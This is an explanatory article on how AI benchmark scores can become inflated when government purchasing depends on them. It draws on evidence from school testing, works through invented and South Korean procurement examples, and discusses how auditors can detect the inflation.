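# Score inflation when AI purchasing depends on public benchmarks

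## What score inflation is and why a buyer should care

Score inflation is a rise in test scores greater than the rise in the ability the test is meant to measure. The term comes from research on school exams, where scores often climbed faster than learning once money or reputations depended on them. The same problem may now arise with AI. Governments buy AI systems, many of them built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out written tasks), and developers advertise those models by their scores on standard tests. If contracts depend on the scores, developers have a reason to raise them whether or not the system gets better at the work. Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of purchasing rules on AI scores, so the case for concern is an inference from measurements in schools and on AI models.

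### How a benchmark works, and why buyers like it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. A benchmark is public if anyone can read the tasks, and often the answers too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues), a review of about 110 critical studies, adds that a research community typically chooses a benchmark as its shared yardstick and takes it to represent some wider task or ability.

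To score a model, an evaluator gives it a set of tasks and marks the outputs. Multiple-choice answers need only an answer key. For open-ended work, such as a summary, a second language model often does the marking, using a rubric that sets out what each grade requires. The main score is usually the share of correct outputs, so a model that gets 420 of 500 questions right scores 84%. The setup affects this number. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to record the wording of the prompts, how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, and how they combine several attempts at one task.

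Such tests are cheap and quick to run. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, describes them as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, as many purchasing offices are. Officials may also be in a hurry. In the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*, Kaye Sklar, a manager at that organisation, describes agencies under pressure to adopt AI and at risk of buying expensive tools that do not work. An official in that position can compare products by their percentage scores and use the scores to defend a purchase.

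US purchasing guidance already allows for benchmark scores. Under a government memo of December 2025, agencies may ask vendors for benchmark scores on bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's note *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the US Department of Energy tells its contracting officers to put "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" into requests for bids, but it names no public benchmark for these thresholds.

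### A test is a small sample

In *Measuring Up*, Daniel Koretz (2008), a Harvard specialist in educational testing, uses a vocabulary test to explain the weakness of any such number. A magazine wants interns with strong vocabularies and tests its applicants on 40 words. Education Week (2008) put the typical high-school student's vocabulary at 11,000 root words, so the test covers less than 0.4% of the words such a student knows. The editor cares about the 40 words only as evidence about the other 10,960, and they are good evidence if the editor picks them carefully.

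Now suppose somebody gets hold of the list, stops every applicant on the way in, and teaches them the 40 words. Scores jump, but vocabularies barely change. The ranking is ruined too, because it now reflects who listened to the lesson. Koretz stresses that the test itself had no flaw, and that the preparation spoiled the conclusion the editor wanted to draw. For the same reason, he objects to calling tests "valid". Validity belongs to a conclusion drawn from a score, and a single score can support one conclusion well and another badly.

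A benchmark of 500 questions is likewise a sample of all the questions that a ministry's staff might ask a model. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, NIST found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer nearly always wants to know generalized accuracy, but estimating it from benchmark results requires assuming that the questions are a fair sample of that universe. This assumption fails for a model that has trained on the benchmark's questions, so a narrow margin of error around its score does not protect the buyer from an inflated score.

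Scores can be inflated even on a benchmark that closely resembles the ministry's own work, because the benchmark is still a small sample of that work and people can prepare for the sample. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) made this argument about school tests that follow the official curriculum.

### Ability, bias and chance

A simple equation separates the parts of a score:

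s = q + b + e

Here *s* is the observed score and *q* is true ability, meaning the share of all relevant tasks that the model would get right. Bias, *b*, is a gap between score and ability that persists if the evaluator repeats the test, and *e* is chance error, which varies from one run to the next. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses nearly the same equation in a theoretical model of how benchmarks lose their value, but there the noise grows as a benchmark ages and becomes less able to distinguish the leading models.

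Chance error comes from which tasks happen to be in the test and from variation in a model's answers. It shrinks as the test gets longer. For a model that scores 80% on 500 independent tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or about 1.8 percentage points. Four times as many tasks would halve it. A longer test does not reduce bias. Koretz compares bias to a bathroom scale that always reads too high, so weighing yourself again gives the same wrong answer.

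Inflation is growth in the bias. Between an earlier test (0) and a later one (1), the change in the score is

s₁ − s₀ = (q₁ − q₀) + (b₁ − b₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

and score inflation is the middle term, b₁ − b₀. Leaving chance aside, that is the rise in the score minus the rise in ability. If an awkward answer format costs a model three points every year, its scores are biased but not inflated, and their rise over time is still a fair measure of progress. The practical trouble is that nobody observes *q* directly. An investigator has to estimate it from some other test that the developer had no chance or no reason to prepare for.

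Pressure to score well can also raise *q*, as advocates of testing hope. Koretz sorts schools' responses into seven kinds. Teaching more, working harder and working more effectively produce real learning, and cheating produces none. The other three are shifting effort towards tested material, aligning lessons with the test, and coaching pupils on its quirks, which can produce real gains, inflation or both. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, explains these three by comparing each skill's weight in the test with its weight in what the user of the score cares about. Scores inflate when the gains come mainly in skills that count for more in the test than to the user.

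AI benchmark scores can become inflated in similar ways. Contamination is the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data, or within the model's reach during the test. It can happen without any intent to deceive, since training data from the open web can easily include a public benchmark. Narrow tuning is training that targets a benchmark's format or task type and helps little outside that benchmark. Selective reporting means publishing only the favourable benchmarks, model versions, test setups or runs.

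### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two social scientists stated the general problem in the 1970s. One was Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate public programmes. His law holds that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the statistic becomes, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt" the very activity that it was supposed to track. The law appears in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Writers often cite the paper as Campbell (1979) because a journal printed it that year.

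Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had far more elaborate precautions. He thought this was because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while census figures had until recently decided very little. He also described a purchase in Texarkana, where a schools programme paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final paper.

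Charles Goodhart, a British economist, coined his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". By his own account, reposted online as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he meant it as a humorous throwaway line. He was referring to the relationships between measures of the money supply and the rest of the economy. Some weakening was to be expected after the shocks of 1973–74, but the breakdown seemed worst in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank paper, cites later work across several developed economies in which the targeted measure again behaved differently from the untargeted ones.

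Campbell's law implies that the bias in a benchmark score should grow with the value of the AI contracts that depend on it. It also implies that AI development itself will suffer, as developers put effort into the tested tasks at the expense of others that the buyer needs. A ministry might choose a benchmark because its past scores tracked how useful models proved in practice, but Goodhart's law implies that basing purchases on those scores may end that relationship. E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised school tests, gave a similar warning in 1951, in a passage quoted by Koretz, that widespread and continued use of a test tends to weaken its correlation with what it is meant to measure.

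Neither law specifies the size of the effect. Public purchasing may add little pressure on famous benchmarks, because developers already care a great deal about them. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. (Such spending need not involve contamination, though a ministry may never pay for as much computing per question.) Public purchasing could matter more for an obscure benchmark, such as a test of tax rules in a small country's language, which developers had no reason to prepare for until a ministry wrote it into a tender.

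### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a ministry wants a system to answer staff questions about benefit rules, and it accepts bids only from vendors whose model scores at least 80% on a public benchmark. An outside examiner later tests the two bidders' models on tasks that are as difficult as the benchmark's but that neither vendor has seen.

| | Public benchmark | Fresh tasks | Gap | Under the 80% rule |
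|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 84% | 70% | 14 points | accepted |
| Vendor B | 79% | 77% | 2 points | rejected |

The ministry rejects the better system. If each test has 500 tasks, B missed the threshold by five questions, well within chance error. The gap between a model's scores on the two tests has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance could easily explain B's 2-point gap but could hardly explain A's 14-point gap. If scores on the fresh tasks are unbiased, the best estimates of *b* on the public benchmark are 14 points for A and 2 for B. These are also the best estimates of inflation if neither model's public score was biased before the ministry announced its rule. Neither model reaches 80% on the fresh tasks, which is a further problem for the ministry.

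If B's score were inflated by the same 14 points as A's, B would score 91% on the public benchmark against A's 84%. Both would pass, and a ministry that picked the higher score would get the better system. But it would expect 9 wrong answers in every hundred and get 23. That difference could easily decide whether staff can use the system without checking each reply, or whether the ministry should have bought anything at all. Equal inflation doesn't change the ranking of bidders, but it makes any judgement about fitness for use unreliable, including one based on a fixed threshold.

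Unequal inflation does the same damage and can also change which vendor wins. The difference between two vendors' scores is the difference in their ability plus the difference in their bias, plus chance error. In the original example, A is 7 points worse than B but has 12 points more bias, so it scores 5 points higher. The weaker vendor scores higher whenever its extra bias exceeds its shortfall in ability, so a small amount of extra bias is enough when bidders are closely matched.

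Koretz draws the same distinction for teachers judged by their pupils' scores. Uniform inflation would not bias comparisons between teachers, but his research with colleagues indicated that inflation varied systematically with the characteristics of pupils and schools. Inflation could vary at least as much between vendors, since each chooses its training data, its tuning and which results to publish.

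## What happened to school test scores when stakes were attached

Researchers check for inflation in school scores with an audit test, a second test of the same ability with low or no stakes (the money, contracts or standing that depend on a score). Pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on both tests. If scores rise only on the high-stakes test, something other than learning has probably raised them. Such studies are scarce. Koretz notes that the data are limited and that policymakers usually have no incentive to make the research possible.

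In the United States, the usual audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils in each state. It gives no scores for individual pupils or schools, so nobody's diploma or bonus can depend on it. To compare tests with different scales, researchers express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. For comparison, the gap between white and black American pupils has ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations on large tests, and third-graders in small classes in Tennessee scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher in reading than those in large classes.

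### An old test, given again

The first study to measure inflation took place in a large, poor urban district that the researchers promised not to name. Until spring 1986 the district gave its third-graders one commercial multiple-choice test, and from 1987 it gave them another. Teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores, though they did not face the formal sanctions that became common later. In 1990 the researchers brought the old test back and gave it to 840 pupils in 36 randomly chosen schools. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, report these results for the median school:

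| | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The figures are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 matches the national median for third-graders in spring, and each 0.1 is one month of a ten-month school year.

The district's published mathematics scores made 1990 look as good as 1986. The median school's score dropped to 3.7 when the new test arrived, then climbed back to 4.3. But on the old test, the pupils of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. The gap between the two tests in 1990 was larger than that, because the old test compared pupils with an older and easier national standard. On updated standards, the median school scored 3.7 on the old test, six months below its score on the new one. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on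 the old test, and one of those scored more than three years lower.

A comparison of the same pupils on both tests produced a similar result. In a group of about 750, the median pupil scored at the 67th percentile nationally in mathematics on the new test and at the 51st on the old one.

The evidence for inflation in this district is strongest in mathematics and less clear in reading. Reading scores on the old test had fallen by four months since 1986, as in mathematics. But scores on the new reading test had never recovered from the switch, and by 1990 the two tests gave similar results once the researchers had updated the standards. The 1986 reading scores may have been inflated and the 1990 scores not, or students' reading may have got worse.

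Koretz and colleagues also wrote a test that covered the same content as the district's new test but used different kinds of question, some open-ended. Because such questions are harder for everybody, they put the two tests on a common scale using pupils in two other districts, one with low stakes and one that used a different high-stakes test. After this adjustment, the first district's pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading on the researchers' test than on the official one.

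### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test with financial rewards and sanctions for schools. Most of the test required pupils to write their own answers or carry out practical tasks. State law required it to follow NAEP's specifications, which made NAEP a very good audit test. Two years later, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about 0.75 standard deviations on the state test and not at all on NAEP, according to a 1995 evaluation by Ronald Hambleton and colleagues that Daniel Koretz summarises. *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 RAND evaluation by Koretz and Sheila Barron, found that after three years, gains in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

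Kentucky's fourth-graders did later improve on NAEP reading, scoring significantly higher in 1998 than in 1994. Confirming the gain took further research because NAEP had left out some pupils with disabilities. Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first thought. An audit test can also mislead if the group of pupils who take it changes.

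Texas had the most celebrated gains, which admirers called the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate, and its scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the TAAS with gains on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, about the same as the national increase. Eighth-grade mathematics followed the same pattern. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP over four years, well ahead of the national trend, but their TAAS gains were still much larger. So Texas seems to have made a real improvement in one of the three areas, and its own test exaggerated the improvement in all of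 them.

The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between white and black pupils. In fourth-grade reading, the gap on NAEP was about one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On the TAAS it was about half as large and shrinking, and the state's education commissioner cited the narrowing as an achievement. Some of the narrowing may have come from a ceiling on the TAAS, since pupils who already got nearly everything right had little room to improve.

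A smaller part of the same research produced the most worrying result for a buyer who has to rank vendors. In 1997 about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took the TAAS and, a few weeks later, three other tests of mathematics and science. Individual pupils' scores on TAAS mathematics and the other mathematics test had a correlation of 0.46 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). School averages usually agree better than individual scores because chance errors cancel out, and the schools' averages on the three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. But their averages on TAAS mathematics and the other mathematics test had a correlation of only 0.02, so the TAAS would have been almost no help to a parent looking for the school with the best results on the other test.

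Klein and colleagues warn that these schools were not typical of Texas. With only 20 schools, the data would fit a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 would be a poor basis for choosing a school. Poorer schools did worse on the other tests, as they usually do, but on the TAAS the poorest schools did better than those in the middle. The researchers suspect that schools with many poor pupils spent more time on test preparation.

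In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007), the economist Brian Jacob compared the two tests question by question to try to explain the Texas gap. NAEP has open-ended questions and lets pupils use calculators or rulers on many others, but he found that these differences did not account for the faster gains on the TAAS. Differences in the skills and formats that the tests used did explain the faster gains among fourth-graders, as one would expect if teachers had concentrated on the TAAS's particular mix. These differences did not explain the eighth-grade gap.

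Koretz lists Jacob's 2005 study of Chicago among those that found disparities like Kentucky's. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* describes Chicago as the first large urban district with a comprehensive accountability system. The district began by ending "social promotion", the practice of moving pupils up a grade regardless of their results. Klein and colleagues point out that holding back the weakest pupils can also raise a grade's average scores, because the pupils who reach that grade are then older or stronger.

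### State tests against NAEP since 2009

Researchers studied Kentucky and Texas partly because their gains looked too good, so the two states may not be typical. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, matching two-year changes on state tests with NAEP changes in the same state, grade and subject between 2009 and 2024. It excludes the pandemic years and any period in which a state changed its test, leaving 628 pairs. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Since 2015, state scores have risen by 0.04 standard deviations every two years while NAEP scores have fallen by 0.01, so an official looking only at the state test would have seen steady progress.

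This study shows that the gap is widespread and persistent, and its statistical model allows for chance error in NAEP's results, which earlier studies did not. But the gap is about half the 0.08 that Andrew Ho found across 26 states in 2003–05 and that Jacob found across four states in the 1990s. Kentucky's reading gap was about fifteen times as large, so Kentucky looks like an extreme case.

reardon and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to inflation. If teachers follow the state curriculum well, pupils may learn more of what the state tests and no more of what only NAEP tests. The timing is also a little awkward for the inflation account, which predicts the biggest gaps in the first years of a new test. Many states introduced new tests around 2014 or 2015, yet the gap in 2015–17 was 0.04, no larger than in later periods.

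State scores still contained useful information. States that improved more on their own tests tended to improve more on NAEP, with an estimated correlation of 0.61 since 2015. But the gap between state and NAEP trends varied widely from state to state. Even after the researchers subtracted the average gap from every state's trend, state results typically missed the true NAEP trend by 0.07 standard deviations, more than the average gap itself. Subtracting the same amount of inflation from every state's score would therefore not have produced trustworthy results.

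### What teachers did

Some of the most direct evidence about what caused score gains comes from teachers. Kentucky teachers reported making broad changes to their teaching as well as doing focused test preparation. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers credited the first gains in their schools far more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

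Real gains from more, harder or better teaching should also show up on an audit test. Some of the fourth-grade mathematics gains in Texas may be real.

Shifting time towards tested topics is harder to judge. It can inflate scores when the shift is within a subject. Moving an hour from history to mathematics does not inflate the mathematics score, because pupils may well know more mathematics at the end of the year (and less history). New York's eighth-grade mathematics tests covered only 58% of the state's standards over three years, whereas the Massachusetts tests for the same grade covered 90%. One New York algebra standard, on the angles that parallel lines make, appeared six times in four years. Another, on expressing the same numerical information as arithmetic, algebra or a graph, never appeared. If a teacher drops the second to spend more time on the first, pupils do get better at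 angles and earn their marks, but their total overstates how much algebra they know. If the neglected topic were unimportant, the shift would do no harm and might do good.

Coaching teaches pupils to exploit the form of the questions. New York's seventh-grade tests included five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵. Four of the five showed four numbers and asked for the largest. Koretz explains that teachers can coach for this by telling pupils to pick the number with the biggest small raised figure and, if two are tied, the one with the bigger number in front. Pupils can do this without knowing what an exponent is. A test-preparation book in Massachusetts suggested memorising the most common right-angled triangles with whole-number sides, such as 3:4:5, instead of learning to use Pythagoras's theorem. Such coaching makes the score misleading even about the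 single skill the question is meant to test. Coaching's one legitimate use is to explain a format so unfamiliar that pupils would otherwise score below their ability.

Investigators have documented outright cheating in Texas and elsewhere. Ho and Polikoff's *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2025) lists cheating, coaching and "triage" among the unintended results of holding schools and teachers accountable for scores. In triage, schools concentrate on pupils close to the pass mark.

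Coaching and shifts within a subject depend on teachers knowing roughly what the next test will contain. They usually do, because test-makers have good reasons to repeat themselves. Adapting an old question costs less than inventing a new one, and similar questions make it easier to compare scores from year to year. Teachers and parents also protest when an important test contains surprises. Koretz cites research by Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak that found larger gains on questions about skills that had counted for more in previous years, as one would expect if schools were studying past tests and teaching accordingly.

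### The case against blaming stakes

Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, argues that this research misidentifies the cause of score inflation. He attributes it to lax test security, whatever the stakes.

His main evidence is the episode that first made score inflation famous. In the 1980s John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, found that every state using nationally standardised commercial tests claimed to be above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. With one exception, in Texas, the tests Cannell studied had no formal stakes, although education researchers took the effect as evidence that high stakes inflate scores. States kept these tests mostly for monitoring after a federal court, in *Debra P. v. Turlington*, stopped Florida from withholding diplomas on the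 basis of such a test because schools had not taught all pupils what it covered.

The tests had terrible security. School districts bought them off the shelf and administered them without outside supervision, so staff could read the questions in advance and give pupils extra time. Many districts used the same version year after year, so even honest teachers came to know the questions. Cannell blamed dishonesty and lax security, and Phelps accuses education researchers of dismissing that explanation because they disliked high-stakes tests.

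Phelps sorts tests by security and stakes:

| | Tight security | Lax security |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | No inflation: SAT and ACT college admission tests, professional licensing exams | Inflation possible: some district and state exams |
| Low stakes | No inflation: NAEP | Inflation possible: Cannell's tests |

On this view, securing the test would stop inflation, and lowering the stakes would achieve nothing. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, adds that inflation in Cannell's data was worse in states with a history of weak results, whether or not they had a high-stakes programme. He complains that researchers count newspaper coverage as "high stakes", which would make every statewide test a high-stakes one.

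He also criticizes the use of audit tests, arguing that pupils have little reason to try on a test that does not count, so a poor result may show only that they were bored. If that is right, comparing a high-stakes test with NAEP means checking a good measure against a bad one. He objects that nobody outside the research team knows which district or tests the 1991 study used, and that such studies leave out other possible causes, such as test security.

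### How well the evidence answers him

The 1991 study also checked whether pupils tried less hard when a test didn't count. A few weeks after the district's own testing, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the same test, a new version built to the same specification and difficulty, with nothing depending on the result. Less effort should have lowered their scores, but their median scores were within one month and two percentile points of their official scores in all three subjects. Lack of effort is therefore an unlikely explanation for gaps of six or seven months on the other tests.

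The parallel form is also evidence against the simplest kinds of cheating. Teachers who had taught the exact questions, or allowed extra time on the day, would have raised scores on the official test but not on the researchers' version. Preparation for features the two versions shared, such as topics and question style, seems to have inflated the scores. The check isn't conclusive, because the group was small and pupils had just had practice on the official test, which could have hidden some loss of effort.

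Low effort on NAEP matters less in the Kentucky and Texas studies because they compared gains. Klein and colleagues argue that if pupils try equally little every year, their scores are always too low, but the change between years is still accurate. Effort on NAEP would have to fall over time to create a false gap between gains on the state test and gains on NAEP, and none of these comparisons measured whether it did.

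Phelps has a point about NAEP's unreliability, but not for the reason he gives. reardon and colleagues estimate that less than half of the variation between states in two-year NAEP changes reflects real differences. The rest is noise, which they attribute mainly to NAEP's small samples, typically about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject. This noise makes NAEP a poor guide to one state's progress over two years. It cannot explain why scores rise faster on state tests on average across hundreds of comparisons, because random errors would overstate NAEP gains about as often as they understate them.

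Phelps's claim about security is harder to settle. Texas wrote a new version of the TAAS every year and published the old questions, so reused questions cannot explain its gains. But teachers gave the test to their own pupils, an arrangement Phelps distrusts. Between 2003 and 2007, states with stronger written security policies did not have significantly smaller gaps with NAEP, though a written policy may have little to do with what happens in classrooms. No study discussed here varied the stakes while keeping security the same. Even the 1991 study randomly assigned only the test each school took, and not the pressure on its teachers.

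The SAT and the licensing exams are weaker counterexamples than they look. Flat or falling scores can still be inflated if ability has fallen further. Ruling that out would take an audit test, and Phelps does not offer one. Still, secret, frequently changed questions quite plausibly protect these exams from inflation.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Koretz accepts that teachers in the 1991 district faced no formal penalties, but argues that what matters is whether educators feel strong pressure to raise scores. Phelps accepts that administrators inflated low-stakes scores to make themselves look good. So both think concern for reputation can be enough to motivate score inflation when people have the opportunity. They disagree about how much formal rewards and penalties add, and the school studies do not quantify this.

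### From pupils to models

Both explanations of score inflation in schools, high stakes and lax security, also predict inflation on public AI benchmarks, although neither side was writing about AI. A buyer of AI systems can therefore expect inflation without deciding which explanation is right. High scores bring developers prestige, whether or not government contracts add to the pressure. A public benchmark also has no security, so it would fall in the lax column of Phelps's table whatever the stakes.

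They suggest different remedies, however. Phelps would keep the questions secret and have outsiders run the test. The 1991 study suggests that this may not be enough. Its pupils did just as well on a parallel form they had not specifically prepared for, because it was so similar to the test they had prepared for. Similarly, secret tasks built to a public benchmark's specification should expose a model that has memorised the answers, but could miss narrow tuning to the benchmark's format and task types. The gap in the school study appeared when pupils took a different test of the same subject, so an AI audit probably also needs some tasks that test the same abilities in a different way from the benchmark.

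The ways of raising school test scores also have close equivalents in AI benchmarks. Benchmarks, like school tests, are small samples that become predictable when people reuse them or write new questions to an old pattern. A developer can add training data on the topics a benchmark covers at the expense of others a buyer needs, much as a teacher shifts lesson time toward tested topics. Tuning a model narrowly to the benchmark's style of question resembles coaching. Open-ended tasks don't necessarily prevent the problem, since Kentucky's scores were inflated even though its test consisted mainly of written answers and practical work.

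Leaked questions are a bigger danger for AI benchmarks than for most school exams, because a model can memorise whole test sets if they appear in its training data. No child could learn the answers to every question on several long tests.

Auditing should be much easier for AI benchmarks than it was for school tests. The pupils of 1986 had moved on by 1990, so the researchers had to compare different children and adjust for classes that were not typical of their schools. They also had to delay the parallel form so that it would not give pupils practice for the official test. An AI auditor can give the same fixed version of a model an old benchmark and a new one on the same day, and repeat both as often as the budget allows. The model will not learn from the first test if the auditor starts each task afresh and the developer does not train on the results. If last year's model is still available,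 the auditor can test it on this year's tasks too. Adding tasks costs little and reduces chance error, the main weakness of NAEP. The auditor can also mix audit questions into the main test.

Boredom should not affect a model's score either, but the amount of computing it uses on each question can. If a developer lets its model reason for an hour on each public question and the auditor allows only a minute, the audit score will be lower even if nobody has prepared for the benchmark. The auditor needs to use the same settings for both tests, preferably the ones the buyer will pay for.

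The amount of score inflation found in schools can't be used to estimate inflation in AI benchmark scores. The school studies measure gains against the spread of scores among pupils, and a single model has no such spread. A state's average also combines the choices of thousands of teachers, some of whom coach heavily and others very little, whereas one company's training decisions affect every copy of a model it sells. AI ability can also rise much faster than children's learning, so a large inflated gain may accompany a large real one. Buyers therefore have to measure the inflation for each model rather than subtract a figure taken from school studies.

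## Finding out how much public money depends on a benchmark score

Before looking for inflation, a buyer should work out what a higher score is worth to each vendor. That indicates which benchmarks a vendor had reason to prepare for, and roughly how many extra points it needed. A simple formula helps:

value of one more point = (chance of winning with it − chance of winning without it) × value of winning

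A winning bidder can gain reputation and computing power as well as money. The chance of winning depends on how the buyer uses scores to decide, so the same extra point can be worth a lot to one bidder and nothing to another.

### Four ways to attach stakes to a score

The simplest arrangement is a minimum score, like the invented ministry's 80% on a benchmark of 500 questions. A model whose long-run average is 79% will pass about 30% of the time because of chance error. Raising its average by one point increases its chance of passing to about half. For a model that averages 74%, an extra point improves the chance by less than half a percentage point, and a model that averages 90% passes anyway. Extra effort therefore helps most just below the minimum, as it did for the schools that concentrated on pupils close to the pass mark. Nobody appears to have looked for this pattern among AI vendors.

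A buyer can instead count the score as points in a bid, alongside price and other criteria. If 20 of 100 points depend on the benchmark in direct proportion, each extra percentage point earns 0.2 points, whether the model goes from 60% to 61% or from 90% to 91%. Every bidder then has some reason to raise its score, and no special reason to stop at a particular figure. The buyer can express this incentive in money by working out how much more a bidder could charge and still win if its benchmark score were one percentage point higher.

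When vendors are ranked for a prize, an extra point matters only if it moves a vendor past a rival, so it is very valuable in a close race but worthless to a vendor far ahead or behind. A vendor can never be sure its score is high enough, because its rivals may be improving too. If it suspects them of tuning to the test, it has a reason to do the same.

The fourth arrangement is a contract in which the vendor promises that its system will reach a certain score after the award. If the buyer only checks whether the system reaches that score, the promise works like a minimum score. If the buyer pays less for each missing point, the vendor earns more for every point up to the promised score and nothing extra for points above it. Either way, the vendor has months to prepare for a test it knows about, as the contractors in Texarkana did when they taught pupils the answers. The risk of score inflation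 is much smaller if the system is tested on new tasks that the vendor cannot see.

### South Korea's contest for a national AI model

South Korea has used both points and a ranking in a contest to build a national AI model. The government is supporting developers rather than buying a finished system. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) describes the project, which was launched in June 2025 to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Teams compete in rounds, and the government drops the weakest.

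The firms that survive receive computing power, data and the title "K-AI company". *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that after the August 2026 round, the government planned to provide about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of the year, up from about 768 in the first. The firms' reputations were also at stake. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT at first withheld the names of the August category winners because publishing the winners' names in January had brought those firms more recognition than their scores deserved and risked stigmatising the others.

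In January 2026 the ministry marked five teams out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert assessment and 25 for user ratings. According to Digital Today, ten of the 40 benchmark points came from a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, and 20 came from 13 international benchmarks that all the teams took. The other ten came from five benchmarks matched to each team's target, a leading international model that it hoped to equal. LG AI Research and Upstage both got full marks on the matched benchmarks, whereas the best score on the shared ones was 14.4 out of 20. If teams could choose their targets, a team could make full marks easier to get by choosing a weaker model.

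LG scored highest on the benchmarks, with 33.6 out of 40. The ministry dropped NC AI, which had a low benchmark score, and Naver Cloud, which had done well enough on the benchmarks but failed a separate requirement to train its model from scratch. It then added another place, which went to the startup Motif Technologies.

For the August round the ministry kept the 40–35–25 split but changed the benchmarks. Now 25 points came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), a public index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine tests, and 15 came from the NIA's test. The user ratings came from 49 heads of AI startups, who controlled 15 points, and 185 members of the public, who controlled ten. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the full results:

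| | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAII, raw score | 35.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 47.4 |
| AAII, points out of 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA test, raw score | 728.7 | 732.4 | 705.8 | 702.8 |
| NIA test, points out of 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts, out of 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Startup heads, out of 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public, out of 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
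| Total | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif came first on the index by ten raw points and last on everything else, and the ministry eliminated it.

The official weights are a poor guide to what decided the result. Experts could award up to 35 points, but their highest and lowest team scores were only 2.4 points apart. Users could award up to 25, and their combined ratings had a gap of 5.0. The gap was 4.1 points on the index and 0.7 on the NIA test. A buyer who wants to know how much depends on a benchmark should therefore estimate the likely gap between bidders' points, as well as the maximum available.

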